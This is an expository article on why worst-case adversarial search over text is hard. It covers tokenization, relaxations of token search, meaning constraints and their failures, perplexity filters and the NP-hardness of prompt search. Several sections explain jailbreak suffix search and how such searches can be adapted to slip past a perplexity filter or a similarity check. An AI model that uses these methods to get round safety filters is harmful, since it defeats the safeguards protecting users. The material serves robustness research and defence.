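# Why adversarial search over discrete token inputs is hard and how it is relaxed

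## Searching for a worst-case text

An adversarial search looks for the input on which a machine-learning model does worst, among all the inputs that some rule allows. For a language model or text classifier, the input is text, and the rule may allow, say, a synonym in place of any word, or any twenty extra symbols at the end of a question. Researchers run such searches to find out how badly a model can fail and to produce failures on which to train it. The search is routine on images but hard on text, because text consists of separate symbols rather than quantities that can change slightly. Nearly every practical method for text therefore solves an easier problem instead. A method's usefulness depends on how close its answer is to the true worst case, which usually nobody can compute.

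### From text to vectors

A language model does not work on letters. A program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens: units that are often whole words but can also be pieces of words or punctuation marks, all from a fixed list, the vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the usual rate at about 1.25 tokens per English word, so a sentence of 16 words comes to about 20 tokens. (Most tokenizers could spell one string with several different token sequences, which causes trouble when a search edits the tokens directly.)

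Each token has a number, its index. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives the example of "induction", which has index 14355 in the vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 50,257 tokens. Vocabularies have grown since. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, found 128,256 tokens in the public tokenizer files for Meta's Llama 3, 200,019 for GPT-4o and 248,044 for Qwen 3.6.

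The index is only a label, so token 14356 need not have anything to do with induction. The model needs a vector to do arithmetic on a token, and textbooks describe two steps for getting one. The first is to represent the token as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. The second is to multiply that vector by the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token. Because the one-hot vector has only one nonzero entry, the product is the token's row, called its embedding. Real implementations look the row up in a table instead, which gives the same result with far fewer operations (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, gives about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers each, or roughly a billion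 numbers that the model learns in training along with its other weights.

After the embedding lookup, the model's computation is smooth, or close enough for calculus to apply. The embedding table is where discrete tokens become continuous vectors, and most methods for searching over text differ in how they handle that step.

### Training against the worst case

The standard statement of the problem comes from work on images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimization inside another. Let θ stand for the model's weights, s for an input, c for the correct answer, and A(s) for the set of allowed variants of s. The loss is a number that is high when the model does badly. Training then aims at

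```
min over θ  of  the average over (s, c)  of  [ max over s′ in A(s)  of  Loss(θ, s′, c) ]
```

The inner maximization, in brackets, is the adversarial search. It holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed input with the highest loss. The outer minimization then changes the weights to reduce that loss. If the worst allowed input has a low loss, so does every other allowed input, including those no attacker has thought of yet. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and a search that stops short of it underestimates the model's worst-case loss.

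The formula itself changes little for language models. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) defines A(s) as the set of prompts an adversary can build from a request the model should refuse, and replaces the loss with the probability that the model complies. The paper adds that in practice an attack only approximates the inner maximum, and that attacks on discrete text must evaluate many candidates, which takes a lot of compute when the search runs repeatedly inside a training loop.

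For images the approximation is cheap. Mądry and colleagues allow every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some small amount ε, and they search that set by projected gradient ascent:

1. Start from a random image in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed distance in its direction.
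4. Clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

The loss is not a concave function of the pixels, so the procedure could get stuck on a low peak. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five example images. The runs ended at points far apart from one another but with very similar loss values and no outliers. A network trained against this attack kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against the strongest attacks they tried. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, the figure was 46%. They acknowledged that, even for images, the restarts don't prove that the search finds the worst case, because an isolated peak with a much larger loss could still exist and gradient methods would have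 trouble finding it.

### What breaks when the input is text

This procedure fails at step 2 when the input is a sentence. A token's index takes only whole-number values, and the numbering is arbitrary, so the loss has no derivative with respect to it. One can still get a gradient by bypassing the table lookup and differentiating with respect to the embedding, or with respect to the entries of the one-hot vector as if they could be fractions. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the one-hot vector. Either gradient is well defined, but it describes the loss only near the current token, and no other token is that close.

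The distance from one token to the others depends on the representation. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) calls the one-hot vectors an orthonormal basis, meaning that each has length 1 and is at a right angle to all the others. Any two are therefore √2 apart, whether the tokens are "film" and "movie" or "film" and a semicolon. Embeddings lie at different distances from each other, but they are still scattered points with empty space between them.

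A very small invented example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that a text has only one position that may change, and that three tokens may stand there: the original o and two alternatives, p and q. Their embeddings have two coordinates, x and y, and the model's loss at any point of the plane is

L(x, y) = xy + x − 0.75x² − 0.25y.

| Token | Embedding | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| o (the original) | (0, 0) | 0 |
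| p | (2, 0) | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| q | (0, 2) | −0.5 |

The true maximum of the loss over the three allowed tokens is 0, and the original token already reaches it, so an attacker cannot raise the loss by substituting another.

If the image procedure takes a step of length 0.1 from o, the new point is not any token's embedding, whatever the gradient's direction. The obvious projection, moving to the nearest allowed token, returns the search to o, so steps of that size never reach another token. A point has to move more than 1 unit from o before p or q becomes the nearest token. The loss can curve over that distance, so the gradient at o may not predict the loss at the end of the step.

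One response is to drop the projection onto tokens and let the attack change the embeddings freely within some distance. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes this approach, continuous adversarial training, which replaces the search over prompts with projected gradient steps on the embeddings. It is much faster and seems to help. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that a 2024 method of this kind made models considerably more robust to discrete attacks, with orders of magnitude less computation.

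*SecPO* (2026) reports less encouraging results for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Its experiments tried six configurations of embedding attacks while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and none improved on training with a fixed collection of textual attacks. Stronger inner searches did lower the attacker's success rate. In one configuration, going from five gradient steps to ten cut it from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 45.2% to 25.9%. These results may well be compatible with the more encouraging ones, since *SecPO* compares against a defence that already trains on text. Still, a plausible reading is that the model lost general ability in exchange for protection against inputs that no attacker can send, because attackers send text and an arbitrary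 point in embedding space generally doesn't correspond to any text.

### How many texts there are

With only three candidates, we can find the worst one without a gradient by evaluating the loss on each. Real texts have too many possible combinations for this, and the number of combinations depends on which of two different problems we are solving.

In word substitution the text has a meaning that must survive. The attacker may replace each word only by members of its substitution set, a list of similar words that includes the original. Without such a limit the exercise makes no sense: replace "good" by "bad" in a film review, and a classifier that changes its verdict has made no mistake. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allow up to eight neighbours per word, which together with the original makes nine choices. The choices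 at different positions multiply, so 20 words with nine choices each give

9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ texts.

A computer that evaluated a million variants per second would need about 385,000 years to try every variant of a text with only 20 words, if each word had eight acceptable neighbours. For the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median number of allowed variants was 10³¹ and the largest was 10²⁷¹, even though many words had fewer than eight acceptable neighbours.

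Capping the number of changed words makes exhaustive search feasible only if the cap is small. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) represents each variant as a list of integers, one per position, where 0 means the word is unchanged, and allows at most m nonzero entries. With 20 words, eight alternatives for each and m = 4, there are about 20 million texts, few enough to check one by one on a fast model. With m = 10, there are more than 10¹⁴. The paper also proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

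Free-suffix search has no meaning to preserve. The user's text stays as it is, and the attacker appends a fixed number of tokens, any tokens at all, so as to make the model begin its reply with some chosen phrase. A harmless instance would be to find 20 tokens which, placed after a question about the weather, make the model start talking about lemon cake. Zou and colleagues state the task as a minimization of the negative log probability of the chosen phrase, and *Claudini* (2026) still uses essentially the same definition. Flipping the sign turns it into a maximization like the one above. With the Llama 3 vocabulary the number of candidates is

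128,256²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰² token sequences.

The two problems also differ in how many single changes are possible. A 20-word text with eight alternatives per word has 160 neighbours that differ in one word, so a search can evaluate them all. A 20-token suffix has about 2.6 million, too many to run through a large model at every step.

The suffix problem is easier than word substitution in some respects. Its allowed set is enormous but clearly defined, since it contains every sequence of 20 tokens, and an attacker needs only one that works. Word substitution has a far smaller set, but deciding which texts belong to it takes judgement. A defender who wants to show that no allowed text does harm must first define exactly which texts are allowed.

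### Errors in two directions

Exhaustive search is infeasible, so any value a method produces is an estimate of the true maximum, and it matters whether that estimate is too high or too low.

A concrete attack gives a lower bound on the maximum loss. If it finds an allowed text with a loss of 3, the maximum is at least 3, but it may be much higher because the attack may have missed the worst text. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a low loss can come from a poor search as well as from a robust model.

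A certificate is a number that the loss provably cannot exceed on any allowed input, though it may be higher than the true maximum. Jia and colleagues obtain one by building a larger set of loss values that contains all the real ones and is much easier to bound. If no value in the larger set corresponds to a misclassification, the model is robust to every allowed substitution. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because that value may not come from any actual text. In the three-token example, a proven bound of 5 would be a valid but nearly useless certificate, because the true maximum is 0.

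Many methods for text enlarge the set of allowed inputs to a continuous one, which makes the problem a relaxation of the original, and then use gradient ascent to find a local maximum. The enlargement can make the result too high. In the example, the point halfway between o and p has coordinates (1, 0) and a loss of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, higher than at any token, so a method that reports 0.25 overstates what an attacker can do. Gradient ascent can also make the result too low by stopping at a local maximum. Take two tokens on a line, at t = −1 and t = 2, with the loss t². Gradient ascent from t = −0.5 moves left, stops at −1 and reports a loss of 1, while the other token has a loss of 4. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) cautions that for neural networks in general, the gap between a local and a global maximum can be large, and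 that a guarantee requires a provable upper bound instead of gradient ascent. Because both errors can occur, the result of local ascent on a relaxed problem is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true maximum.

A number that isn't a guaranteed bound can still be useful. *Certified Training* (2022) reports a comparison on 100 test images for which exact optimization could compute the true worst case. Gradient attacks always gave values below it, and certificates always gave values above it. A hybrid method, SABR, which computes an upper bound over only a small part of the allowed region, often missed the true value but came closer to it than either of the others. SABR may be the best of the three as a training signal, but its result can't support a safety claim. For text, a lower bound can be recovered by evaluating the loss on an actual, allowed token sequence, whatever method proposed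 that sequence.

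## Why meaning has no simple distance limit

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss only if the rule allows the text it finds. For images, checking this means comparing each pixel's change with the limit ε. The images that pass form a norm ball, which is all the points within a fixed distance of a centre. For word substitution, no known distance tracks meaning well enough for a similar limit to work.

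### What a norm ball provides

The ball is convex, so any blend of two allowed images is also allowed, and a search can move in a straight line from one to the other. Projecting an image back into the ball only requires clipping. A single radius orders all changes by size. Changes within a small radius are roughly those that people fail to notice. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (Raina and Gales, 2023) calls the norm a good proxy for human perception.

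Text lacks convexity because no sentence lies halfway between two others. Projection is easy if each position has its own list of allowed words, since a program can then treat each position separately. It is hard if the rule concerns the meaning of the whole sentence, because whether one word is acceptable then depends on the others.

A radius also doesn't reliably separate changes that preserve meaning from changes that alter it. In the three-token example, p and q both lie 2 units from o. If q is a synonym of o and p is its opposite, every ball around o contains both or neither. Results can also depend on which distance is used. Raina and Gales measured how small a change was enough to fool a classifier, using each attack's own distance, and found little agreement between attacks on which texts needed the smallest changes.

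Readers can see any change of word, so *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes limits on meaning, grammar, the number of characters changed, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Its examples alter Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, "Shall I compares thee" breaks only the grammar, and "Am I gonna compare thee" would make a reader suspicious. Even a change that preserves the meaning can change the correct answer, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a task that involves telling Modern from Early Modern English.

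### Counting edits and listing synonyms

Edit distance counts the characters or words that differ. It suits typing errors, which a reader can correct, but not meaning, because reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes fewer edits than rephrasing the sentence. Morris and colleagues print an attack that changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a film review. The swap removed the negation, and the classifier's verdict went from negative to positive, arguably with good reason. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured how many distinct tokens two texts have in common. In the test pairs, natural reversals shared about 72% of their tokens with the original and faithful rewrites about 6%, so a limit loose enough to allow those rewrites would also allow the reversals.

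Embeddings offer a finer measure, since an attacker can limit substitutions to words whose vectors lie near the original's. But training tends to place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as opposites do. For example, "cheap" and "expensive" both describe hotels and wine. Finding substitutes by having a language model predict a hidden word has the same weakness. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took the 30 words that BERT, a 2018 Google language model, ranked highest for a hidden word in news articles. On average, those 30 words included 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms.

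*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced a method that corrects trained word vectors by pulling known synonyms together and pushing known antonyms apart. Attacks that use these vectors usually set a minimum cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. For vectors of length 1, a minimum cosine of c is equivalent to a maximum distance of √(2 − 2c), so this limit is again a ball, but in a different space. Counter-fitting needs good dictionaries, and *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes their scarcity as a serious bottleneck for Turkish.

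Where the dictionaries exist, counter-fitting handles antonyms well, but it handles synonyms of the wrong sense much less well. Chiang and Lee scored how reliably the cosine separates correct synonyms from various bad substitutes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.98 for antonyms but only 0.63 for synonyms of the wrong sense. In their example, a film review says "I highly recommend it". "Commend" would fit, but "urge" is a synonym only in the other sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. In one published attack that took its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, 75.4% of 26,600 swaps matched a different sense of the original word and only 20.2% matched the right one. Chiang and Lee may have rejected some acceptable swaps, because they relied on a program to identify each word's sense and on WordNet's fairly short lists.

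*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a better result for counter-fitted synonyms. Human annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a swap for 85% of the original texts, and for 71% of texts chosen because the classifier was vulnerable on them. Preserving sentiment is a weaker requirement than preserving meaning, but it may be the relevant one for a sentiment classifier.

Small changes in meaning can also add up. "Fine" could become "acceptable", then "mediocre", then "poor", and each step would look defensible. If two word vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the angle between them is about 26 degrees. Four such steps in the same direction turn the vector by about 103 degrees, so the cosine between the first word and the last is −0.23. Image attacks avoid this because they measure every new image against the original. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast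 Gradient Projection Method*, do the equivalent for text by listing the neighbours of each original word before the search begins and allowing no others. This stops drift at one position, but small changes can still add up across many positions.

### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into one vector, so an attack can require the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered text to stay above a threshold. But this score often changes little when a sentence is negated. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get similar vectors. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in "may" and "may very well" have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. The problem seems to get worse with length,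 since *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that its test for separating negated from lightly altered sentences lost power as sentences grew longer.

Frias audited a deployed system that uses such a score to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. The system flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness. It scored 0.96, and the system flags only scores below 0.60. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because the scores of the bad rewrites (0.83 to 0.9997) overlapped with those of 15 faithful ones (0.87 to 0.99).

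The encoders do respond to meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoder configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. But the score mixes wording with meaning, so the best threshold for one degree of shared wording is wrong for another. Frias's tests used only ten pairs per condition and one annotator, but Chiang and Lee found much the same in news articles, where replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

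### Likelihood and human judgement

A language model's probability for a text measures fluency. It can help detect an awkward substitution, such as one attack's change from "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick", but not a fluent one that changes the meaning, such as "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested how often a word that fits the context also keeps the meaning. They showed crowd workers 100 swaps in context from each of four attacks and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether the meaning was preserved. For BAE, an attack that takes its candidates from BERT and also requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, only 3% of swaps scored above 5, "Somewhat Agree". The best attack, TextFooler, reached 24%.

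Human judgement comes closest to the intended rule, but it is far too slow for a search that tests thousands of candidates, and judges often disagree. When Morris and colleagues asked ten judges to choose among five answers, the most popular answer got about five votes on average. Judgements also depend on how the question is worded. People tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, so two long reviews can be rated similar even when the few changed words reverse the verdict. Morris and colleagues recommend asking explicitly whether the changes preserve the meaning.

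### Published attacks under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues asked human judges whether two well-known attacks, TextFooler and the Genetic Attack, preserve meaning. Both attacks replace words with neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space until a classifier errs, and both were presented as preserving meaning and grammar. For each combination of attack and review dataset, the team drew 100 successful attacks and collected ten ratings of each, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). They required an average of 4 to count meaning as preserved, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the Genetic Attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by the Genetic Attack. Judges who saw a mixture of original and TextFooler-altered sentences told them apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for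 guessing.

The team then let human ratings set the thresholds. The minimum cosine between swapped words rose from TextFooler's 0.50 to 0.90. For whole sentences, they generated attacks at five thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, and judges agreed on average that the meaning survived at 0.98. They also added the grammar checker and ran TextFooler's search again, with BERT as the classifier:

| Dataset | Attack success with original limits | With adjusted limits |
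|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (single sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied text) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it alone brought the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker made almost no difference. Some of the attacks that remained look entirely fair, such as one that changed the classification of a short review by replacing "film" with "films".

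Comparing the success rates of two attacks is a poor test of their search methods unless both search the same set of inputs. TextFooler had reported higher success than the Genetic Attack, but the apparent advantage came from its looser word threshold. Under identical limits on the single-sentence reviews, the genetic search found more successful attacks, 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones, although it needed more than 40 times as many calls to the model.

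Hauser and colleagues were even more critical, estimating that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by the four methods do not preserve meaning. They count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If each swap has a 24% chance of being valid, independent of the others, an attack with two swaps has about a 6% chance and one with three about 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues argue that assuming independence overstates the share of valid attacks, because readers object more to a sentence with several odd words. The assumption could also understate that share if valid swaps cluster in certain texts.

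They also object that thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 reject many swaps that people accept. So success rates fall because the thresholds remove valid texts as well as invalid ones. For word swaps of this kind, the share of texts with a meaning-preserving attack probably lies between the two columns of the table.

### Attacks on the limit itself

A similarity model is itself a neural network, and a search can exploit its errors as well as the classifier's. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) calls an adversarial example first-order if the similarity model correctly rates the meaning as preserved and the classifier is wrong. An example is second-order if the similarity model is wrong, regardless of the classifier's output.

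In one example, the classifier had to decide whether a sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". The original sentence, "Two men are sitting down", follows from it. The altered sentence, "Two women are standing down", doesn't, and the classifier classified it correctly. But the two versions had a similarity of 0.93 under the Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attacks use to limit changes in meaning. An attack with a threshold of 0.9 would count the classifier's correct answer as a failure.

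This undermines the lower bound. The inner maximization runs over the texts that the similarity model accepts. If some of those texts have a different meaning, the highest loss among them can exceed the highest loss among texts that keep the meaning. A stronger search may then increase the error, because it is better at finding the similarity model's mistakes.

Morris measured how exposed a similarity model is by attacking it directly. The attack replaced at least three words with antonyms, used the language model GPT-2 to discard unlikely replacements, and succeeded if the similarity stayed above the threshold. Morris compared its success rate with that of an ordinary synonym attack on a classifier over a range of thresholds, and combined the results into a score that is higher when the limit admits first-order examples before second-order ones. Over nine pairs of classifier and dataset,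 the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore, a rival measure, scored lower on every pair, between 0.29 and 0.59. Yet BERTScore had done better on PAWS, a fixed collection of paraphrases and near-copies with different meanings. Accuracy on fixed examples therefore didn't predict how well a limit would withstand search.

Morris found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones, and took this as a sign that most reported attacks are first-order. That seems optimistic, because the study counted the synonym attack's successes as first-order even though the attack took synonyms from WordNet without regard to word sense. Chiang and Lee later found that this procedure produces mostly wrong-sense swaps.

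### A local geometry built from two models

Perhaps an attack only needs a measure of meaning that works close to the original text. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) build such a measure from two models. The target is the classifier under attack, and the proxy is a sentence encoder that judges similarity. The attack may use any text that moves the proxy's vector by at most η, and they study how far such a text can move the target's internal vector.

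Let u be a list of numbers that describes a small continuous change to the text, such as shifting a little weight from each token to others. For small u, the squared movement of the target's vector is approximately uᵀAu and that of the proxy's vector is uᵀBu, where the matrices A and B come from the two models' derivatives at the original text. The attacker's problem becomes

```
maximize  uᵀAu   subject to   uᵀBu ≤ η²
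```

Its solution is η²λ, where λ is the largest generalized eigenvalue, the largest number for which Au = λBu has a nonzero solution u. Suppose there are only two independent directions of change. A unit step in the first moves the target by 3 and the proxy by 1, and a unit step in the second moves the target by 1 and the proxy by 2. The ratios of squared target movement to squared proxy movement are 9 and 0.25, so λ is 9. With η = 0.1, the target can move by at most η√λ = 0.3.

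This recovers much of what the norm ball offered. The allowed changes form a convex ellipsoid, η serves as its radius, and a formula gives the worst direction. But the formula is a linearization, so it holds only near the original text. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested it on FinBERT, a classifier of sentiment in financial news, using soft tokens. The predicted movement matched the actual movement up to η of about 0.03 and overstated it beyond that. They also generated up to 40 real paraphrases per sentence, and none lay closer than about 0.25, roughly eight times the distance at which the formula stopped being accurate. Even 0.03 is generous, because the linear range appeared only when they started from a blurred text, in which each original token carried only about 42% of the weight.

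The linearized theory predicted that an attacker could flip the verdict on about 97% of the sentences at the largest budgets, but searching all the paraphrases flipped 39%. Some of that gap comes from the small number of paraphrases and some from the linearization. The method is better at ranking sentences by fragility. When a paraphrase within the median budget flipped one sentence but none flipped another, the method ranked the first as more fragile 91% of the time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend it for screening, which seems right.

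Errors in the proxy also distort the geometry. A large λ can mean that the target is too sensitive to a change or that the proxy is nearly insensitive to it. If the proxy is completely insensitive to the change, λ is infinite unless one adds a small constant to B, as the paper does. For example, if the sentence encoder were nearly insensitive to an antonym swap, the classifier's response to that swap would look like a severe weakness.

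### A limit on fluency alone

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, limit how improbable a text may be instead of measuring its meaning, which suits free-suffix search. They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a collection of about a trillion tokens. To estimate the probability of a token given the one before it, they divide the pair's count by the earlier token's count, adding one to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get probability zero. For every window of eight tokens, they compute the perplexity, which here is the geometric mean of the inverses of the seven pair probabilities. They allow a text if every window's perplexity is below 38,276, a condition that 99.9% of natural text meets.

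The check is a table lookup, so there is no second neural network to fool. The threshold works like a radius because raising it only adds to the texts that pass. Averaging makes the check lenient, though. If six of the seven pairs have a probability of 1 in 100, the seventh can be as rare as 1 in 10²⁰, so a text can still pass with one pair that never occurs in the collection.

The filter stopped nearly all attacks by the two strongest methods when nobody had adapted them to it. When Boreiko and colleagues restricted the searches to text within the filter's limit, average success over ten models fell only from 89% to 82% for a random search over token substitutions, and from 28% to 24% for the gradient-based method of Zou and colleagues. A stricter threshold, which 95% of natural text passes, held the random search to about 25% success on one model but rejected more ordinary text. Even the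 lenient threshold, which rejected 0.3% of a set of English requests, rejected 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones.

The limit can only be used to accept or reject a finished sequence. It provides no convexity or projection, so both attacks still have to try swaps of actual tokens and discard the ones that fail.

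## How hard the exact search is

A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. A 20-word text with nine choices per word has about 10¹⁹ variants, but a road map also contains astronomically many routes between two cities. A navigation program still finds the shortest route almost at once by building it from the shortest routes to places along the way. Whether text allows a similar shortcut depends on the model that computes the loss. No such shortcut exists for transformers in general, unless a long-standing conjecture in computer science is false. One often exists for a single attention head, which helps show where the difficulty comes from.

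### What NP-hard means

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, so the search must be restated as one. Given a model, a set of allowed texts and a threshold, does any allowed text push the loss above the threshold? An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Doubling that length might multiply the running time by eight, for example. Exhaustive search is not efficient in this sense, because doubling the length of the text squares the number of candidates.

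The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient program can check. The question above belongs to NP if the texts have limited length, because a text with a high loss is a proof that anyone can check by running the model on it. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that belongs to NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

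Proving that no attack exists is harder than proving that one does. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal protected text. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, and a prompt that works is itself a short proof that one exists. Certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete for a model without randomness, so unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt, some safe models have no short, checkable proof of safety.

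Random sampling is a poor substitute for exhaustive search. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models by fine-tuning and recorded the response to every prompt in sets of 4,096 prompts. In 30 cases at least one prompt revealed the secret, but a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every such prompt in about 41% of those cases.

### From a logic formula to a prompt

To prove a problem NP-hard, one usually takes a problem already known to be NP-complete and translates every instance of it into the new problem. The usual starting point is 3-SAT. It has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each join three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. For example,

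(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c)

is true when a and b are true and c is false. With N variables there are 2ᴺ assignments.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translates 3-SAT into a search for a "hard" prompt, meaning one made of actual tokens. The task is essentially free-suffix search, except that the free tokens come before the query. The loss is again the negative log probability of the wanted answer, averaged over the query-answer pairs if there are several. The problem is to decide whether any prompt of limited length brings the loss down to a given value.

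From a formula with N variables and M clauses, Yu and colleagues build the following:

1. **A vocabulary** with one token for each variable and one for each clause, plus a stop symbol. For the formula above, the tokens are a, b, c, K1 and K2.
2. **A task** with a single query, K1. The correct answer consists of the other clause tokens in order, followed by the stop symbol.
3. **An attention layer** that averages the embeddings of all tokens so far. Each token has its own coordinates in the embedding, so the average contains each token's share of the text.
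4. **Later layers** that turn these shares into scores for the next token. A variable counts as true if its token makes up more than 1/N of the text, and as false if its token is absent. After the token for a clause, the correct next token gets a high score only if that clause is true.

A prompt can therefore encode an assignment by its mixture of tokens. Take 100 copies of a, 100 of b and none of c. After the query K1, a and b each make up 100/201 of the text, or about 0.498, which is above 1/3. The clause for K1 is true, so the model gives K2 a high probability. K2 then joins the text and barely changes the shares. Its clause is true because of b, so the model stops, as it should. (The proof assumes at least six variables and six clauses, but the mechanism is the same.)

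The translation has to work in both directions. Given a satisfying assignment, the searcher repeats the token of each true variable equally often. If at least one variable is false, every repeated token has a share clearly above 1/N. Each correct next token then scores high enough that its loss is at most ln 2/(M + 1), and the total stays below ln 2.

Conversely, suppose some prompt has a loss of at most ln 2. The loss of an answer is the sum of the losses at its steps, so the probabilities of the correct tokens multiply to at least 1/2, and each of them is at least 1/2. A false clause would have pushed one of them below 1/2, so all clauses are true, and the shares in the prompt give the assignment.

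One query–answer pair is enough because the answer contains one prediction per clause, and a single failed prediction puts the whole answer over the threshold. An obvious alternative translation would use a separate pair for each clause.

Two assignments do not fit the encoding. If all N variables are true, their tokens cannot each exceed a share of 1/N, and if all are false, the prompt has no variable tokens. These two assignments can be tested directly on the formula, so they don't affect the result. Some constants in the printed proof also seem too small. With the stated 3M copies of each true variable's token, the clause tokens already written can trigger a penalty meant only to suppress wrong continuations. Using more copies and a larger penalty fixes this and keeps the problem size polynomial.

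Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard too, because a method that always found it would also show whether that loss is below ln 2.

### What other results assume about the model

Yu and colleagues describe their theorem as the first complexity result they know of for hard prompts, which is true only if the problem is read narrowly. The 2019 proof mentioned above had already shown that word substitution is NP-hard. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) recasts word substitution as a set-selection problem that is NP-hard for general objective functions.

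Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, dealt with transformers directly. They considered encoders, which classify a text instead of continuing it, and asked whether any input makes a given encoder answer "accept". The answer depends heavily on how long the input may be:

- If the limit on length is comparable to the size of the problem's description, the question is NP-complete.
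- If the description only states the limit as a number, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which is much harder. A limit of a million takes seven digits to write, so the texts can be exponentially longer than the description.
- Without any limit, the question is undecidable for one idealized class of encoders, so no program can answer it correctly in every case.

Restricting the arithmetic to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, makes the problem decidable for inputs of unlimited length. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved that the problem is still EXPSPACE-complete for a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. Part of the reason is that a small transformer can reject every text up to a length doubly exponential in its size and accept a longer one. Deployed models have a maximum input length,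 so the NP-complete case seems the most relevant in practice.

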